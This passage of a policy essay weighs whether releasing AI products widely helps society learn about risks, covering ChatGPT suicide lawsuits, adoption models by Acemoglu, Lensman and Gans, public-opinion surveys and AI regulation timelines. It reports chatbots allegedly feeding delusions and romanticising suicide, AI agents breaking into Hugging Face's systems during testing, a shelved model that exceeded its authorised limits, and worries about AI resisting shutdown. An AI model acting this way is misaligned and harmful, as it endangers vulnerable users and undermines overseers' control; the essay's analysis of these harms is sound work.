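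The estimates do show how many people a failure in these conversations could affect. OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 had made inadequate responses 65% to 80% less common than in the August version. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work, including psychiatrists and psychologists who compared over 1,800 responses from different models. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. These experts agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so what counts as a good answer is somewhat uncertain. All these figures come from OpenAI.

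The process shows how release can improve a model. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built its new tests around cases that existing models handled badly. On its difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and delusions, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92%. But OpenAI's standard tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm, did not include emotional reliance or non-suicidal emergencies until almost three years after ChatGPT launched. Later users will benefit from the risk that people ran by using the product in those years.

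Some families say their relatives died as a result. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, sued OpenAI over his suicide and accused it of distributing a defective product. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company denied causing his death and said he had broken its terms of use and had begun having suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used the chatbot in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

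More cases followed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five early wrongful-death claims over people aged 16 to 48. A San Francisco court coordinated twelve lawsuits in February 2026, and by 1 December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). By 14 October, eight state attorneys general had each also sued. The states accuse OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger, according to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis's *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (2026).

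These are allegations, and the number of lawsuits can't settle whether ChatGPT caused the deaths. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and some would have died by suicide whatever it said. Courts will have to examine the conversations and circumstances in each case.

In one of the newer cases, Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, six months after OpenAI announced its improvements. His father alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and did not end the conversation when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts. If that is true, the company had not yet learned enough from earlier failures. OpenAI has continued to add protections. Babel's *Матір загиблої дівчини подала до суду на OpenAI* mentions parental controls and a feature from May 2026 that lets the chatbot contact another person when a user reports suicidal intentions. Some of these protections require the user's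 prior agreement and are available only to adults.

### Altman's defence and the question of consent

Altman defended learning from users in an interview with the podcaster David Senra on 24 August 2026. According to a Chinese summary, Huxiu's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026), he said that a company makes a product safe as well as good by putting it into the real world and seeing where it breaks. OpenAI watches for alignment failures, safety systems that don't work and restrictions that users need it to loosen. An overcautious chatbot that refuses to discuss a medical symptom can also do harm, and a developer may learn of the harm only from users.

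Altman said that ChatGPT had gained a billion users in less than four years and that the great majority of people consider it safe. He acknowledged that the work would get harder because the smartest models were about to match the smartest people, but insisted that nobody can solve the problem in isolation from the real world.

ChatGPT's popularity is weak evidence about rare harms. If a product seriously harmed one user in 100,000, a billion users would include 10,000 victims, and nearly everyone else could truthfully say that it had always been safe for them. A private beta, a trial with volunteers or access for selected users can also show developers some of what they would learn from a wide release.

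The philosopher Moti Mizrahi objected to this kind of learning in a 2023 article in The Hill, *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*. He imagined a drug company that released a medicine with known safety problems and promised to address them through "gradual iterative deployment". Nobody would accept this, because we expect drug companies to show first that a medicine is safe and effective, in trials with informed volunteers. He asked why AI companies may use "all of us as guinea pigs without our consent", and wanted them to run similar controlled trials before any general release.

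One reply is that people choose to use ChatGPT and can stop. Another is that medicine also depends on wide release to find rare harms. A trial with 3,000 patients has only about a 3% chance of including anyone who gets a side effect that affects one person in 100,000, which is why researchers continue to study drugs after approval. Mizrahi's article itself mentions these later studies. Delay can also harm people who could have benefited from a medicine or a chatbot sooner.

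The appeal to choice is much weaker for children and for people in the middle of a psychotic episode, and it fails for people who never used the product. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Lawsuits on behalf of both their estates allege that ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her. If that is true, she died because of a product that he had chosen to use. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge allowed the lawsuit by Soelberg's estate to continue. The judge decided only that it did not duplicate the case brought for Adams, and made no finding about what caused the deaths.

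Volunteer trials may leave out the people most at risk. A trial with healthy, informed adults would probably not show how a chatbot treats a suicidal 15-year-old. A developer can partly make up for this by asking clinicians to write difficult cases, as OpenAI did in 2025, and by keeping children off the product until there is better evidence. Mizrahi is then best understood as asking developers to start with clinicians and volunteers and include everyone else later. OpenAI's optional alpha phase is a small step in that direction.

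Consent would matter somewhat less if developers paid for the harm they caused. In a later paper, Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, argues that in many scenarios, making companies liable after the fact works better than restricting them in advance. Whether it does depends on whether injured people can win their lawsuits. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software based service", and product liability law traditionally applies to products. The families argue that ChatGPT's design choices are product defects.

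Liability also can't deal with harms too large for any company to pay for. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop five companies, including OpenAI, from developing the most dangerous AI systems until they can control them safely. Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, one of the four, said executives were taking uncontrolled risks at the public's expense, according to Mediafax's *Google, OpenAI și alte trei companii AI, date în judecată*. He was objecting to development as well as release, but people who had no say would bear the risk of either.

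### Learning by waiting and learning by using

How fast society should adopt AI depends partly on whether people can learn about its harms just by waiting or only by using it. Two economic models lead to different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about this.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be disastrous, some of the sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back and continue to suffer damage. The better the technology is, the more damage it does, because the harm comes from misuse of its abilities.

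Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will come, but each year without one makes it less likely that one ever will. In the paper's numerical example, the estimated chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 quiet years the estimate falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The crucial assumption is that people learn at the same speed however many sectors use the technology.

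A planner who wants the best outcome for society adopts the new technology in a sector once

**gain from using it now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss if the sector is stuck with it after a disaster.**

Here *μ* is the estimated chance that a disaster will ever happen, *λ* is the rate at which it would arrive if it is going to happen, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The planner starts with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and adds the others as *μ* falls. In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years.

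Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster improvement in a technology can justify slower adoption when the potential damage is large. Faster growth makes a disaster worse, while a short delay loses little compared with the large benefits still to come. In their example, full adoption takes almost 60 years at a higher growth rate. Private firms adopt too quickly because they ignore part of the damage to others. For instance, a social media company might profit from disinformation that harms democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes on use, or a "regulatory sandbox" that lets low-risk sectors adopt freely while the riskiest ones wait.

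The exact numbers of years are only illustrations, since nobody knows the right values to put into the model. But the formula shows that the caution comes from sectors being unable to switch back. If every sector could switch back, *η* and the right-hand side would both be zero, and the planner would adopt the technology as soon as it was more productive than the old one.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans models a planner who chooses how widely people use AI in each of two periods. Using AI brings a benefit, but it may also do damage that exceeds the benefit. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out after the first period equals the share of possible use that the planner allowed. That chance is zero with no use, 50% with half of possible use, and 100% with full use. Gans calls this learning by doing and contrasts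 it with "lab learning", where researchers can discover harm without anyone adopting AI.

In the table's example, each unit of use brings a benefit of 1 and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. The second period counts 90% as much as the first. Each entry is the best level of use in the first period, calculated from Gans's payoff formulas. In the lab-learning column, if AI is harmful, researchers have a 50% chance of detecting the harm before the second period.

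| Chance that AI is harmful | Nobody can learn | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

(Two solutions printed in the January 2024 draft, for the reversible threshold and the irreversible level of use, don't follow from its payoff formulas. The table's values do.)

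If the planner can't learn from using AI, they should use it only when the chance of harm is below 25%, because above that the expected damage exceeds the benefit. If use reveals whether AI is harmful and the planner can withdraw it, they should accept a chance of harm of up to about 39%, because the information is worth an expected loss in the first period. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, describes the precautionary argument as "turned on its head" in this second case, which is the one that most favours fast adoption.

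If adoption is irreversible, how much AI use the planner should allow depends on their initial expectations. A planner who thought AI was probably worth using should hold back a little, because they could be stuck with it. One who was slightly too pessimistic to use it at all should allow some use in order to learn. If a laboratory can provide the information, the planner in this example should wait for it.

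Gans argues that laboratory studies work well for things that behave the same way outside the laboratory, such as drugs or building materials, but less well for human behaviour. Researchers in a laboratory might find that AI makes it harder to assess students, but miss that students later find new ways to learn with it. They might also find a social media algorithm harmless because its effects on behaviour appear only after many people use it.

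Gans also finds that, when adoption is reversible, defences reduce the value of learning by doing. If society has already limited the damage AI can do, it gains less from discovering the harm early. In this model, the practical defences Altman also calls for weaken one of his reasons for releasing products widely.

### Reversible and irreversible harms

The sycophantic update fits Gans's reversible case quite well, because OpenAI learned from use and could restore the previous model in about a day. But that case covers only the decision to deploy. If a sycophantic answer had persuaded someone to stop taking essential medicine, withdrawing the model would not have undone the harm to that person. The harm from a reversible release is therefore tolerable only if few people are seriously hurt before the company acts.

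Acemoglu and Lensman's model suits adoption that society can't reverse. Their example is schools, which might be unable to give up language models even after learning that the models harm students. Releasing open weights is also irreversible, because a developer cannot recall downloaded copies. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for waiting also requires that people can learn about the harm without widespread use. That is plausible for the risk that an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, which specialists can investigate under controlled conditions, but less plausible for the effects on schools, because somebody has to use AI in a school to find out.

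For harms that are both hard to reverse and visible only in use, a trial in a few places is often best. Acemoglu and Lensman, who built one of the two models, acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, and say this could justify experiments in a few sectors. Gans, who built the other, recommends small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited, rather than a pause in development, in Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*.

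The calculation about rare failures strengthens the case for small trials. In Gans's model, a trial at 3% of full use has a 3% chance of revealing a harm. In the earlier example, 300,000 conversations, also 3% of 10 million, gave a 95% chance of revealing one. With this faster learning in Gans's model, a 35% chance of harm and reversible adoption, a 3% trial is worth nearly three times as much as full use. If adoption is irreversible, the small trial is better than a large launch even when the chance of harm is only 20%.

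Full use is still better than a small trial in one of these cases, where adoption is reversible and the chance of harm is 20%. The planner expects AI to do more good than harm from the start, so a trial would delay the benefits. This is probably the strongest economic argument for releasing an ordinary chatbot widely, and it relies on the product's usefulness as well as on what people learn from it.

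The argument fails when the possible damage is very large. In Gans's reversible case, if the damage were 1,000 times the benefit, full use would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below about 0.2%. A small trial would not be much safer if a single failure could do all the damage. If a model might help someone start a pandemic, or might escape its developer's control, the developer needs evidence that doesn't come from the public's experience.

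## Whether using AI shows people what is coming

Public use of AI is a poor way to discover catastrophic dangers, but it might still teach people what to expect. The third premise of the argument for release is that people learn what AI can do by using it. This prepares them for superintelligence only if they also learn something about systems that don't exist yet.

### Sutskever's case for showing the AI

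Ilya Sutskever argued for this in November 2025, even though his own company had planned to skip weaker products. He told Patel that AI is hard to discuss because the systems that matter most don't exist yet and are hard to imagine. He compared this to a young person trying to imagine being old and frail, who can talk about it but then goes back to a life in which it isn't real. Sutskever thinks most people who work on AI have the same difficulty, because future AI will be so different from what they see every day.

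He doesn't think essays solve the problem. People may find it interesting to read about what AI will do, but he called seeing an AI do it "incomparable". His advice was to "communicate the AI, not the idea". Over the previous year he had come to place more importance on deploying AI incrementally and in advance, and he said this might change his company's plans.

A released product shows people only today's AI, so they still have to imagine what future AI will be like. Sutskever partly accepts this, saying that AI doesn't yet feel powerful because it makes mistakes, and that people find future AI hard to imagine because they look at today's. If so, the public may not understand what is coming until it sees a much stronger system. Developers would then have to release a system powerful enough to change people's minds but still weak enough to be safe, and AI may become dangerous soon after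 it becomes that powerful.

### His predictions and the events of 2026

Sutskever predicted three changes as AI became visibly more powerful. The first was that fierce competitors would start working together on safety, as OpenAI and Anthropic had already done in a small way. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). These were separate promises more than joint work, so the prediction has only partly come true.

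He also expected governments and the public to want to do something about AI, and so far this looks right. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported a federal investigation of the industry. Eight states had sued OpenAI by October, and surveys show growing public concern.

His third prediction was that AI companies would become "much more paranoid" about safety. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It later shelved a new model that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). But Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions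 to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Released products don't seem to have caused most of this new caution. OpenAI's pause came after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. The model that OpenAI later shelved had not been released. Sutskever was right that seeing powerful AI would make companies more careful, but the companies' own staff saw it before the public did. Only the states' lawsuits clearly came from a released product.

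The order of events doesn't prove what caused what. For example, years of using chatbots may have helped the public understand the news about Hugging Face.

### What surveys show about use and concern

In the United States, use of AI and concern about it have risen together. The table's figures come from the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) and a later Pew survey. They also come from a poll by Research!America, a group that promotes health research, and from two Swiss surveys compared in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025).

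| Source and sample | What people reported | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues: 5,119 US adults in 2026 | They use AI chatbots | 33% (2024) | 49% (February 2026) |
| Pew Research Center: 3,488 US adults in 2026 | They are more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life | 37% (2021) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Research!America: Americans | AI presents significant risks (the alternative was that it has tremendous potential to improve life) | About 33% (2020) | 49% (2026) |
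| Baumann and colleagues: 1,514 and 1,488 Swiss residents | It is "not acceptable at all" for AI to make certain decisions, such as hiring or medical diagnosis | 24% (early 2022) | 30% (summer 2023) |

The two figures for chatbot use aren't exactly comparable. In 2024 Pew asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, and put the question only to those who had heard at least a little about chatbots.

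Americans are also worried about the future. Gottfried and colleagues found that 40% expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 16% expect a positive one. Most (63%) think AI is advancing too quickly, and only 2% think too slowly.

But people can become more concerned about AI without understanding what is coming. The statement about risks in the Research!America poll gave job loss, loss of privacy and data abuse as examples, so someone could agree with it without having thought about superintelligence. Baumann and colleagues asked people to consider AI in use today and its obvious further developments, and to ignore "unrealistic systems that surpass human intelligence".

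In a Swedish survey reported in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), many respondents put both human-level AI and uncontrollable superintelligence more than 20 years away. They may be right, since experts also disagree about the dates. But people who expect to have 20 years will feel little urgency about preparing, however often they use a chatbot.

### Why users and non-users are hard to compare

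The online survey in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) found that most non-users had negative opinions of both AI's capabilities and its impact, while users were overwhelmingly positive about both. This difference doesn't establish that using AI improves people's opinion of it, because people who already like AI may be more likely to use it. Suppose that half of 100 people like AI and half dislike it, and that 80% of the first group and 20% of the second decide to use it. Then 40 of the 50 users like AI, compared with 10 of the 50 non-users, even if using it changes nobody's mind.

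Comparisons with experts have the same problem. In a 2024 Pew survey cited by The Next Web (2026), 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Experts have far more contact with AI, but people who are optimistic about AI are also more likely to make a career of it.

Age groups show the opposite pattern. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. Yet 48% of those under 30 expect AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Young people may have learned something worrying from using AI, or they may just be more worried about finding a job.

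The Swiss surveys took place before and after the launch of ChatGPT, but they don't show whether using AI made people warier of it. The researchers interviewed different people each time, and everyone in Switzerland lived through the same surge of news about AI. By the second survey, 45% of respondents had tried ChatGPT and 96% had heard of it. People may have become warier from using AI, from reading about it, or for some other reason.

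### Experiments on AI's successes and errors

Experiments can avoid this problem by randomly assigning what each person sees. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people judge AI as they would judge a person. They asked 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT would solve school mathematics problems. The model solved 82% of the full set. Participants expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard, but it did not. They also lost more confidence in it when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

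This way of judging works for people, because someone who can't add probably can't do calculus, but it works badly for AI, whose abilities are more uneven. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) describes an experiment in which people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

Strange errors can therefore convince users that AI is weaker than it is. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some wrong answers from a real parenting chatbot that was very accurate overall. Some participants saw mistakes that a person might make, such as answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install it. Others saw odder mistakes, such as answering the same question with advice on baby food. The two kinds of answer were equally useless, but trust fell 75% more after the odd ones. Of the participants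 who saw odd mistakes, 39% then chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues found less sign of this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026). They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Failures on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than failures on hard ones.

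The bids suggest that people adjusted in the right direction but not by enough. If the tool had kept succeeding 90%, 70% or 50% of the time, a chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 or 25 cents. From the highest success rate to the lowest, this value fell by 20 cents, but the bids fell by only 6. However, participants had to write their own instructions to the tool, and they may reasonably have doubted that they would do as well as the examples.

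People can also trust AI too much. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people assign each of 60 problems to either an AI or a human, and showed them the result each time. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best strategy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI.

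For about half the participants, the AI had a name and its answers appeared as if someone were typing them. The others saw a plain "black box". At the end, 34% of the first group chose the AI for everything, compared with 15% of the second group. Most people in both groups found the best strategy, so experience taught them something, but the friendly presentation made learning harder.

How a product behaves may matter more here than how people write about it. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 people articles that described AI in either humanlike or neutral language, and the language made little difference to participants' views of AI.

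People can also use AI successfully and misjudge their own performance. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes two experiments in which about 500 participants performed better with ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done.

### Whether ideas can change minds without the AI

Sutskever's argument also assumes that words are a poor substitute for seeing AI, but there is some evidence that they work better than he suggests. Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people excerpts from three articles about severe dangers from AI. Afterwards, these readers saw AI's impact on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence that their view of AI's impact changed was extremely strong, though the change may not have been large. The result on safety testing is less clear, because the researchers asked different questions before and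 after. They couldn't tell whether the articles affected people's beliefs about losing control of AI.

A public talk also had a measurable effect on people's views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a Harvard event where Soares presented the argument of the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad rose from about 51% to 57%. It rose by 12 percentage points among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, and fell slightly among the ten who considered themselves experts.

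These people had chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who is one of the study's two authors. The survey also can't show whether the new estimates were more accurate or how long they lasted. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes more casual polls of Americans about arguments for AI risk, and the organisers found the results very confusing.

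Words can evidently change some people's views within an hour. To test Sutskever's claim that seeing AI is far more powerful, researchers would have to compare the two directly. They could assign some people to use a frontier model for several weeks and others to read about it, then ask both groups what they expect AI to do next. Assigning people to use AI is practical. The *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) asked one group to use AI for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while another group used it as usual. The study examined attachment to AI, but the same method could test what people learn about AI's future.

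### Getting used to AI

Even if a new model surprises people at first, the surprise may not last. Sutskever himself told Patel that "we get used to things pretty fast". He was referring to the enormous sums companies invest in AI, and he expected AI's later effects on the economy to feel much stronger.

Some evidence suggests that people's feelings about AI fade as they rely on it more. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. They reported becoming more dependent on AI, while their average score for positive attitudes toward it fell from 3.84 at the start to 3.65 at the end. Their average score for negative attitudes also fell over that period, from 3.45 to 3.17, despite rising slightly at first.

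These people may have become used to AI, but they may also have tired of answering the same questions, and there was no comparison group. Weaker feelings aren't necessarily bad for preparation. A person who has learned what a chatbot can and can't do may be calmer for good reasons. It would be more worrying if people stopped noticing that the chatbot was improving.

Familiarity can also make a chatbot seem better. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants saw a chatbot as more competent and useful with each session and felt closer to it. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), showing people reminders of the risks while they used a chatbot made them think its answers were less likely to be correct, but did not change their overall trust in chatbots.

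Some people's opinions keep changing, though. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports three surveys in which respondents came to see AI as more reliable. But the share who considered it cheating to use AI for an academic thesis fell from 67% to 39%, then rose to 70%. People can become comfortable with AI in everyday tasks and still object to it where the stakes are higher.

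### The rate of change

A person who tries a chatbot once learns roughly what it can do that day, but not how fast it is improving. About half of American adults did not use chatbots in February 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues, and only 24% used them every day. Someone who gave up on a free chatbot in 2023 after a few silly answers may still expect AI to give answers like those.

One advantage of frequent releases is that regular users can compare each model with the last. But they will notice an improvement only if they ask for something the old model did badly. If a chatbot already writes good birthday messages, a far more capable model won't seem very different to someone who uses it only for that. Users also can't see progress in models that a developer hasn't released.

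Even people who notice each improvement may underestimate the next few. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) lists exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate growth that builds on itself, among the reasons warnings about extinction fail to engage people. Suppose AI can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every six months. Someone who sees it grow by an hour in the first six months and expects the same gain every six months will predict seven hours after three years, but the true figure will be 64.

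People who know AI well make similar mistakes. Kestin and Soares point out that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted in 2021. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong records as forecasters, said in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If experts underestimate progress, ordinary users probably won't learn how fast AI is changing just by chatting with it. They would need to see old and new models attempt the same difficult tasks, and developers could publish such comparisons without releasing the newest model.

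### Loss of control

Ordinary use may even give people the wrong idea about losing control of AI. The worry is about a much more capable system that has reasons to avoid being switched off and the ability to do so. A chatbot answers when someone writes to it and stops when they close the window, so people who use one often may come to think that AI can always be switched off.

AI experts also disagree about whether AI can always be turned off, despite their technical experience. In a survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI whose work is too difficult for people to check directly) agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Learning about safety research may have changed some experts' minds, or experts who were already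 worried may have been more likely to read it.

The public also responds more to harms closer to everyday life. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk the least. A University of Zurich study, reported by Neuroscience News, found that texts about existential threats made people more afraid of those threats, but people still worried more about present problems such as biased decisions and job losses.

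A real incident may connect worries about current AI problems with worries about future catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August 2026 in which conservatives and liberals reacted to messages about AI risk. The most successful message began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face attack, and then turned to future catastrophe. Focus groups show how people react to a message rather than what the public believes, but the result fits part of Sutskever's argument, because people were responding to something AI had actually done. However, they learned about the attack from a description, and it came out of a company's own testing, so no product had to be released for them to learn about it.

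## Whether public use leads to laws, institutions and defences in time

Public concern about AI makes people safer only once it leads someone to pass a law, build a competent agency or fix the software. The fourth premise of the argument for release is that this will happen before superintelligence arrives. ChatGPT had been public for four years by 30 November 2026, which is long enough to compare the dates of releases with the dates of responses.

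### The adaptation cycle

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle that society has to keep repeating:

1. Identify, forecast and assess a risk from AI.
2. Find possible responses and compare them.
3. Carry out the best ones, measure whether they work, and return to the first step.

They call the capacity to do this "resilience". One of their examples is spear phishing, in which a criminal tries to get into a company's systems by sending an employee a message tailored to that person. AI makes these messages cheaper to write.

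First, somebody has to notice the threat. Some information exists before anyone uses a model, such as reports that a developer is training something unusually large, or tests of the finished model. For example, a tester could have the model write scam messages to volunteers playing accountants and count how many click. Usage data and incident reports come later. Incident reports are weak evidence here because a victim rarely knows whether AI wrote the message. Bernardi and colleagues consider this a general difficulty, since AI's role in a harm is often much less direct than tobacco's role in disease.

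In the second step, the company looks for places to interrupt the attack. It can avoid some attacks by making its staff's names and contact details harder to find. It can defend against the rest with training, software that flags suspicious messages, and a rule that nobody opens the most sensitive files without a colleague's approval. To remedy a successful attack, it can keep false documents on its servers so that the thief can't trust what he has stolen. The company could test the training by giving it to half the staff and then sending everyone a fake phishing message.

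In the third step, it pays for the measures that work and keeps watching what criminals do. If they switch to phone calls with cloned voices, the cycle starts again.

Each kind of measure reduces a different factor in a simple product:

**expected harm = number of attempts × share that succeed × loss from each success**

Suppose criminals send 10,000 messages a year, 1 in 1,000 succeeds and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If avoidance, defence and remedy each halve one of these factors, the harm falls to $1.25 million. But if cheaper AI also doubles the number of attempts every six months, there are eight times as many after 18 months, and the harm is back at $10 million. A company that takes 18 months to complete the cycle would have to cut the harm by seven eighths each time to keep it from rising.

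Adaptation therefore depends on speed as well as knowledge, and release directly provides only knowledge. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after its harm was widely understood. People in government, business and research have to share an understanding of what to do, institutions need the money and skill to do it, and countries often have to coordinate. Wide release may help with shared understanding, but it doesn't fund or staff the institutions that have to act.

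Some responses can begin before a product is released. Two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work to protect infrastructure in anticipation of AI that finds software flaws. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release because it gives society more time to adapt.

### Releases and responses, 2022 to 2026

The table gives the time from ChatGPT's launch to several official responses. For the White House accord, an attack in July 2026 is the more relevant starting point.

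| Response | Date | Time since ChatGPT's launch | What probably prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and the United States announce AI safety institutes | November 2023 | 11 months | New products and expert warnings together |
| EU negotiators agree on rules for general-purpose AI | December 2023 | 12 months | Work that began before ChatGPT and changed because of it |
| Those EU rules begin to apply | August 2025 | 32 months | The same |
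| California's governor signs a frontier AI law | September 2025 | 34 months | Mainly expert warnings about future models |
| New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | December 2025 | 37 months | Mainly expert warnings about future models |
| Six companies sign the White House accord | September 2026 | 46 months | An attack by an unreleased model, and developers' own calls for limits |

The EU's AI Act is the best evidence that a product can change a law. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, mainly to regulate particular uses of AI. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) says that ChatGPT surprised European policymakers and led to significant adjustments. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) describe the European Parliament's draft of June 2023 as the first to take full account of general-purpose AI. General-purpose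 models can do many different tasks, so they don't fit a law organised by use.

But the EU was already working on rules for general-purpose AI when ChatGPT launched. Six days later, on 6 December 2022, the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states, adopted a version of the AI Act with a new section on general-purpose systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*. ChatGPT's influence is clearer in what came next. According to a later Council document, the Council's version had covered general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses and had let the Commission adjust the requirements, while the Parliament wanted requirements for the underlying models. General-purpose AI became one of the most disputed subjects in the final negotiations, which ended after a 36-hour session.

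The causes are harder to separate for the safety institutes. Britain set up a taskforce on frontier models in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT and one month after OpenAI released GPT-4. In the month between, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause on training anything stronger than GPT-4. Experts had warned about AI for years, but the products gave them a larger audience. The new British institute also had little to inspect at first. Bernardi and colleagues reported in 2024 that it still had no access to frontier models before deployment. One explanation was that developers found it difficult to coordinate with institutes in several countries.

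California's law depended less on anything the public had experienced. State senator Scott Wiener introduced a first bill in February 2024 to prevent mass casualties and similar catastrophes, though no chatbot had caused one. The governor vetoed it and appointed a group of experts, and Wiener's second bill became law a year later. New York's RAISE Act addresses similar risks. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) describes the bill as requiring developers to publish safety plans and disclose major incidents. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026), more than four years after ChatGPT appeared. Without popular chatbots, legislators might have ignored the experts, so release may have helped indirectly.

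In Washington, the fastest responses followed events inside companies. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, and two days later two members of Congress introduced an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system. As introduced, it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it. The bill was still in committee in late November.

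The White House accord came 70 days after OpenAI's disclosure. The heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. But the accord is voluntary (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). A White House task force has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

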